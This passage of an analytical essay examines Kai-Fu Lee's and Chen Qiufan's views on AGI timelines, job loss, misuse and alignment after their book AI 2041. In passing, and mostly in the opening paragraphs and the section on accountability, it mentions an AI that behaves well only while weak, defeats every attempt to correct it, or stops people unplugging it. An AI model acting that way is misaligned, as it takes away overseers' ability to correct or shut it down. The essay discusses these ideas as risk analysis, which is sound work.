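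Lee's view holds as long as people can survive a failure, notice it and still change the system. That is true of the insurance app and mostly true of deepfakes, privacy and jobs, although a correction may come too late for a particular worker. Yudkowsky and Soares are right if an AI becomes able to defeat every attempt to correct it before engineers have found the faults that matter. If AI improves gradually, and weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, engineers will get many attempts before the dangerous one. But those attempts will teach them much less if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to do anything else.

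Lee's confidence therefore depends on his forecast. If superintelligence does not arrive by 2041, the problem of having only one chance to get it right does not arise in the period he covers. Even so, he did not fully trust trial and error with autonomous weapons, because he feared that it might take a catastrophe for people to learn.

### The reviews

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was hopeful. The Financial Times, quoted at the front of the British edition, wrote of its "alarming picture of a world shaped by AI", while Mal Warwick on Books found it troubling but balanced. Robbins joked that in the book humanity gets abundance but the reader loses their job and possibly their life. He credited Lee with raising the dangers, including the "existential crisis of autonomous killing machines", but thought Lee's solutions started out specific and became fanciful.

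Wolfe attributed the difference to the two authors. Lee writes about AI's potential and Chen uncovers the problems, although Lee is quick to acknowledge them in his essays. This seems right for "The Golden Elephant" but less so for the weapons, where Lee's essay on them is one of the darkest parts of the book.

The harshest review came from Hernandez, in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, who accused Lee and Chen of "AI boosterism". He thought they dismissed the worst futures too easily, and that the details of their stories showed this. In "The Job Savior", for instance, the answer to mass unemployment is fake jobs in a virtual world. Hernandez also took the idea of a hostile superintelligence further than any other reviewer, but he drew it from a Harlan Ellison story about a computer that becomes self-aware and tortures the last five people alive. Lee had complained about this kind of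 science fiction, and neither he nor Hernandez discussed a machine that might be dangerous without hating anyone.

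## How Lee and Chen have spoken about AI since the book

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after *AI 2041* came out. Lee soon decided he had underestimated how fast AI was advancing, and in July 2023 he launched 01.AI, a Beijing company that built its own large language models. The speed surprised Chen too, but he said much less about where it might lead.

### Lee on whether AGI had arrived

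Lee told TIME in 2023 that "by some measures, we've already achieved" AGI, and that by other measures it was "within grasp". The magazine described AGI as technology that can do most cognitive tasks better than a human. Lee did not say which measures he had in mind.

But that summer, in his foreword to the paperback of Lee and Chen's book, published in March 2024, he had written that "we have not yet attained" AGI because the models cannot do everything that humans can. The two statements can both be true if AGI means the ability to do most tasks in one and all tasks in the other.

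In the foreword, Lee compares himself to Alexis de Tocqueville, who warned the French parliament in January 1848 that it was sleeping on a volcano and did not know how right he was. Lee ends with Arthur C. Clarke's 1964 prediction that machines would be the most intelligent inhabitants of the future, and adds, "We are seeing this vision come to life." That sounds a lot like superintelligence, but Lee gives no date for it and does not revisit the forecast in his last-chapter essay, where he did not expect the singularity by 2041.

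Lee came much closer to a retraction in February 2024, when he changed his forecast and named the assumption that had failed, in a conversation published by the Economic Club of New York (2024). The moderator asked how someone with his experience could have been caught off guard. Lee replied that he had found it inconceivable that AGI could emerge from teaching a model to predict the next word. He had thought that "five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed" (he had said a dozen in the book), and he said OpenAI had proved him wrong.

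Lee also told the club that the best AI had an IQ of roughly 300, though he admitted that this was "not IQ exactly". He seems to have taken a test on which AI scored about 90 and multiplied by three. Real IQ scores rank people against one another, so 300 means very little. He made a more useful comparison when he said that matching AI would take a few hundred PhDs in a room, each answering the questions in their own field. No single person knows that much, but superintelligence would have to beat the best of those PhDs at their own subjects.

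### Ninety percent of people at ninety percent of tasks

Lee gave his most exact definition of AGI in October 2025 at Digital Bridge, a technology forum in Kazakhstan. According to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025), he said AGI would arrive when AI was better than 90 percent of people at 90 percent of tasks. He expected this to happen around 2030.

This test is easier than it sounds, because most people cannot do most specialised work at all. A second-year student of Hungarian, for example, speaks the language better than well over 90 percent of humanity. An AI could therefore pass while doing nearly every job worse than an ordinary professional. But Lee did not say how to count the tasks, and the test could be very hard if they include plumbing and nursing, because robots lag behind language models.

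| Date | What Lee meant by AGI | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | General intelligence with self-awareness and emotions | Perhaps hundreds of years, if ever |
| 2021 | Matching human intelligence in every way | Not by 2041 |
| Mid-2023, foreword | Doing everything that humans can | Not yet attained |
| 2023, TIME | Several measures, which he did not name | Already achieved by some |
| October 2025 | Better than 90% of people at 90% of tasks | About 2030 |

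The dates in the last column changed partly because the definitions changed. Lee clearly came to expect faster progress, whichever definition is used. But he did not say in 2025 that AI would match people in every way by 2030, and he has not clearly replaced his 2021 forecast with a new one that uses the same definition.

Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) covered the launch of his new book at Peking University that August. He still thought that AI lacked intuition and creativity, which he called the "right brain", although it beat people at "left brain" work. He argued that AI models could never have come up with the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT on their own.

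The division between left brain and right brain is a popular metaphor, not good neuroscience. Lee's examples are also odd, because no person produced any of those things alone either. Thousands of people did, building on earlier work. By August 2026 AI had found new results in mathematics, which surely takes some creativity. Lee also moved the line between the halves. In December he listed strategy and brainstorming among the "left brain things" most at risk from AI, though strategic thinking had been one of his six obstacles in 2021 and most people would call brainstorming creative.

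### The job-loss estimate

Lee made the December remarks in a video interview for a Fortune conference in Macau. In 2019 he had predicted that AI could displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within fifteen years. Ganglani (2026) quotes him in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* as saying that this now looked "very conservative", because language models and agents had improved faster than he expected, but he gave no new figure.

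This is hard to reconcile with what he had said two years earlier. In *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, Ma (2024) reports that Lee called another of his forecasts, that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027, "uncannily accurate". If he believed that in 2024, he should already have thought 40 percent by 2034 was too low. With 2027 only weeks away, half of all jobs have plainly not disappeared. The forecast could be correct only as a claim about the work AI is able to do, not the work people have lost.

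Lee's percentages also leave out new jobs. Ganglani cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that the American economy will lose roughly 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. Under the same estimate, only about one in seven displaced workers will have a smooth path to a new job. Lee worried most about poor countries, which have many routine workers and probably no "AI tycoons" to tax.

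### What Lee fears

Since 2023 Lee has mostly warned about misuse and about companies that race carelessly. He told TIME that people might use powerful AI to create weapons or spread misinformation. At the Economic Club he called existential threats "legitimate problems", then turned to business because that was what his audience had come for. Later in the conversation, he said he worried more about lost jobs, a widening gap between classes and countries, and "bad people" who might invent a biological weapon or manipulate an election.

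He also said he would favour a pause in AI development if it could be "implemented and reliably detected", but he thought it could not. Inspectors can look for nuclear material, but he saw no equivalent for AI, and he dismissed building an off switch into the chips as science fiction. A moment later, though, he said American limits on chip exports could force a developer to pay more, take longer and settle for a model that was not quite the best. So governments had some control over the largest projects, even if they could not stop every hobbyist.

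By October 2025 Lee was more worried about AI companies. He said in Kazakhstan that they "do not pay attention to the development of safe, controllable models" and released them without proper testing. He thought a large-scale crisis might push the industry to behave better. In both of his bad scenarios, people direct the AI: superintelligent models fall into the wrong hands, or a society lives under AI surveillance like that of *1984*.

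Lee briefly touched on loss of control in an early 2026 interview with Eleanor Olcott of the Financial Times. He said it was "almost certain" that a bad outcome from AI would come from an American company, either through abuse or because "some error" had left a door open. A Chinese translation posted in Lee's name is more explicit about the error, using a word that means "out of control". It also softens the prediction to the harm coming from American companies first.

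His reason was that American companies believe the first to reach AGI will crush all the others, so they hurry and take less care. They also have the most advanced models. He said people in China expect steadier progress in which the lead keeps changing hands, and that companies there learn from one another like a study group.

Lee has a commercial interest in this argument. By 2026, 01.AI was building AI agents for businesses on top of open-source models, so the closed American laboratories were his competitors. He may still be right, since a race probably does encourage companies to cut corners. But he told Olcott that Chinese models trail American ones by about six months on average. If so, a dangerous ability that appeared in American models would reach Chinese ones about six months later, and many Chinese models are free to download.

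In 2024 he responded to the worry that open models would help people make bioweapons. He said that closed models might be even more dangerous because fewer people understand them, and that openness had not made the Linux operating system less secure. The comparison is weak because users can install a repair when someone finds a flaw in Linux, but nobody can recall a model from a terrorist who has already downloaded it.

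In December 2026 Lee told the Fortune conference that AI's "fatal flaw" was that it could not be held accountable. "What are you going to do? Unplug the machine or remove the software?" he asked. He wanted a human in charge of every important task, directing what might be 10,000 AI workers and answering to the board for them. Lee's concern was that unplugging a machine does not punish it, whereas Russell had worried that a capable machine might prevent people from unplugging it. A manager can take the blame for 10,000 AI workers without understanding what they are doing, and Lee did not say how one person would keep up with them.

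### Chen on doom and extinction

Chen complained to Haime in February 2022 about the "false narrative" of dystopian AI, by which he meant killer machines, but he was much gloomier about people. Haime asked what anyone could do about governments that misuse AI, as China's does to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Chen replied that governments everywhere were becoming more powerful and taking more control of private data, and that the pandemic was pushing people to give up their rights. Unless someone invented an alternative to capitalism and the modern system of government, he expected extremism and war, which he said would be "the doom of human civilization".

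In this story, AI is a tool of surveillance, which is close to the danger from tyrants that Robbins thought *AI 2041* had neglected. Chen also spoke of extinction, but in connection with climate change. He said that if countries refused to cooperate, people would end up killing each other and die out like the dinosaurs.

He still did not want less technology. He called it the only valid tool people had and said that without further development there was "no exit" for humanity. His main complaint about AI's progress was that it used far too much energy, most of it from fossil fuels.

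A box beside the interview lists *2001: A Space Odyssey* among Chen's favourite things, although it is one of the two films he had just blamed for the false narrative. He recommended *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence*, in which the scientist James Lovelock predicts machines that think thousands of times faster than people. Lovelock expected them to coexist peacefully with living things because they too would need a cool planet. Chen therefore knew of at least one hopeful account of superintelligence, but he did not discuss its argument with Haime and may not agree with it.

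### Beyond fear and favour

In August 2023, Peltsch (2023), in *AI provides us a mirror to look into our spiritual mind*, presented Chen as expecting AI to change both the global political order and how people see themselves. That November, Chen told Qu and Liu (2023), in *Sci-Fi Luminary Chen Qiufan on AI and Chinese Literature Abroad*, that AI was developing at "a surprising pace" and that his stories might come true in less than two decades. He called the book's predictions "rational, linear projections", but also said they drew on the exponential growth of computing power. The stories had left out AGI, so his comment about when they might come true is little evidence of his views on it.

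The same article reports that at the Paris Peace Forum that month, he described people and technology as living in symbiosis and compared this to Daoism, the Chinese tradition in which "everything is interconnected". He said humans are one of many kinds of intelligence on the planet and must learn to live in harmony with technology. He wanted people to get beyond the "fear and favor binary" and stressed that they still had the power to learn, adapt and make changes. In the full title of an essay about 2040 for Elon University, *The boundary between the organic and artificial, the sentient and insentient*, Chen (2023) predicted that this boundary would erode.

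Symbiosis does not guarantee a good result, because in biology the word covers parasites as well as partners. Chen knew this. In an undated podcast for the International Science Council's Centre for Science Futures, he said that science and technology sometimes seemed to him like a species with its own purpose, with people as the host and technology as the virus, "or the other way around". A partnership tends to last when each side needs the other. Lovelock offered a reason why very intelligent machines might want living things around, but Chen said more about how people should behave towards machines than about why the machines would behave well in return.

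### Whose values?

In the podcast, Chen also made his most direct comments on alignment. He pointed out that people in different countries and cultures do not share a single standard, and asked how anyone could then align a machine with human values as if everyone held the same ones. He wanted anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists to help, because he thought technology companies were leaving out the human factor.

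This is a serious problem, but Russell and Yudkowsky worried more about how to make a very capable system reliably pursue any chosen goal. People disagree about religion and politics, but nearly all of them want humanity to survive, and engineers would still have to make the system pursue that goal. Once they know how, Chen's question becomes more pressing, because somebody must then decide what the system should value.

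Chen suggested finding a way to put the values of Buddhism and Taoism into the machine. He liked the Buddhist idea that all sentient species are equal. This might not be safe for people, because we kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, and a machine that counted every creature equally might conclude that the others would be better off without us. Buddhism also teaches its followers not to kill, so a machine that learned the whole tradition might be gentler than one that learned only about equality. Chen did not discuss this. His own objection also applies to his suggestion, since most of the world is neither Buddhist nor Taoist.

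Earlier in the podcast, the host, Paul Shrivastava, had come close to asking about superintelligence when he asked whether AI would at some point understand more than humans can. Chen answered by imagining a model of the whole Earth that would learn from animals, plants, fungi and the environment through a layer of tiny sensors, and help people feel the suffering of other species. He took the idea for the sensors from *The Invincible*, a novel by Stanisław Lem. In the novel, swarms of tiny machines that nobody controls defeat the crew of a heavily armed spaceship, but Chen mentioned only the swarms' collective intelligence.

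He did see limits to AI. He thought it could teach Taoism better than any priest or monk because it knows so much, but Taoist practice involves the body, and AI has neither a body nor self-awareness. Asked whether AI could have a soul, he said that consciousness might be a spectrum, with even a rock or a river having a little. If so, a machine could have some too, though perhaps without self-awareness.

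One part of an undated video conversation on Imaginize.World is headed "Biggest crisis today is losing our sense of purpose of living", and another is about AI reuniting humans as a species. In these interviews, Chen did not give a date for AGI, estimate the odds that AI would cause extinction, or say whether people could control a superintelligence. The dated interviews are all from 2022 and 2023, so he may well have changed his mind since. He may also have said more in Chinese.

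### The public statements

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The prominent names near the top of the list include Ya-Qin Zhang, who succeeded Lee as head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, but not Lee or Chen. Lee quotes the statement in full in his foreword and names several famous signers, but he does not say he signed it. He calls it "stark" and soon turns to drones, disinformation and jobs.

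In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported more than 800 signers on the first day, including Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 71,000. It is unclear whether Lee or Chen signed. Lee had said in 2024 that he would support a pause if someone could enforce it, but a ban on superintelligence would face the same enforcement problem.
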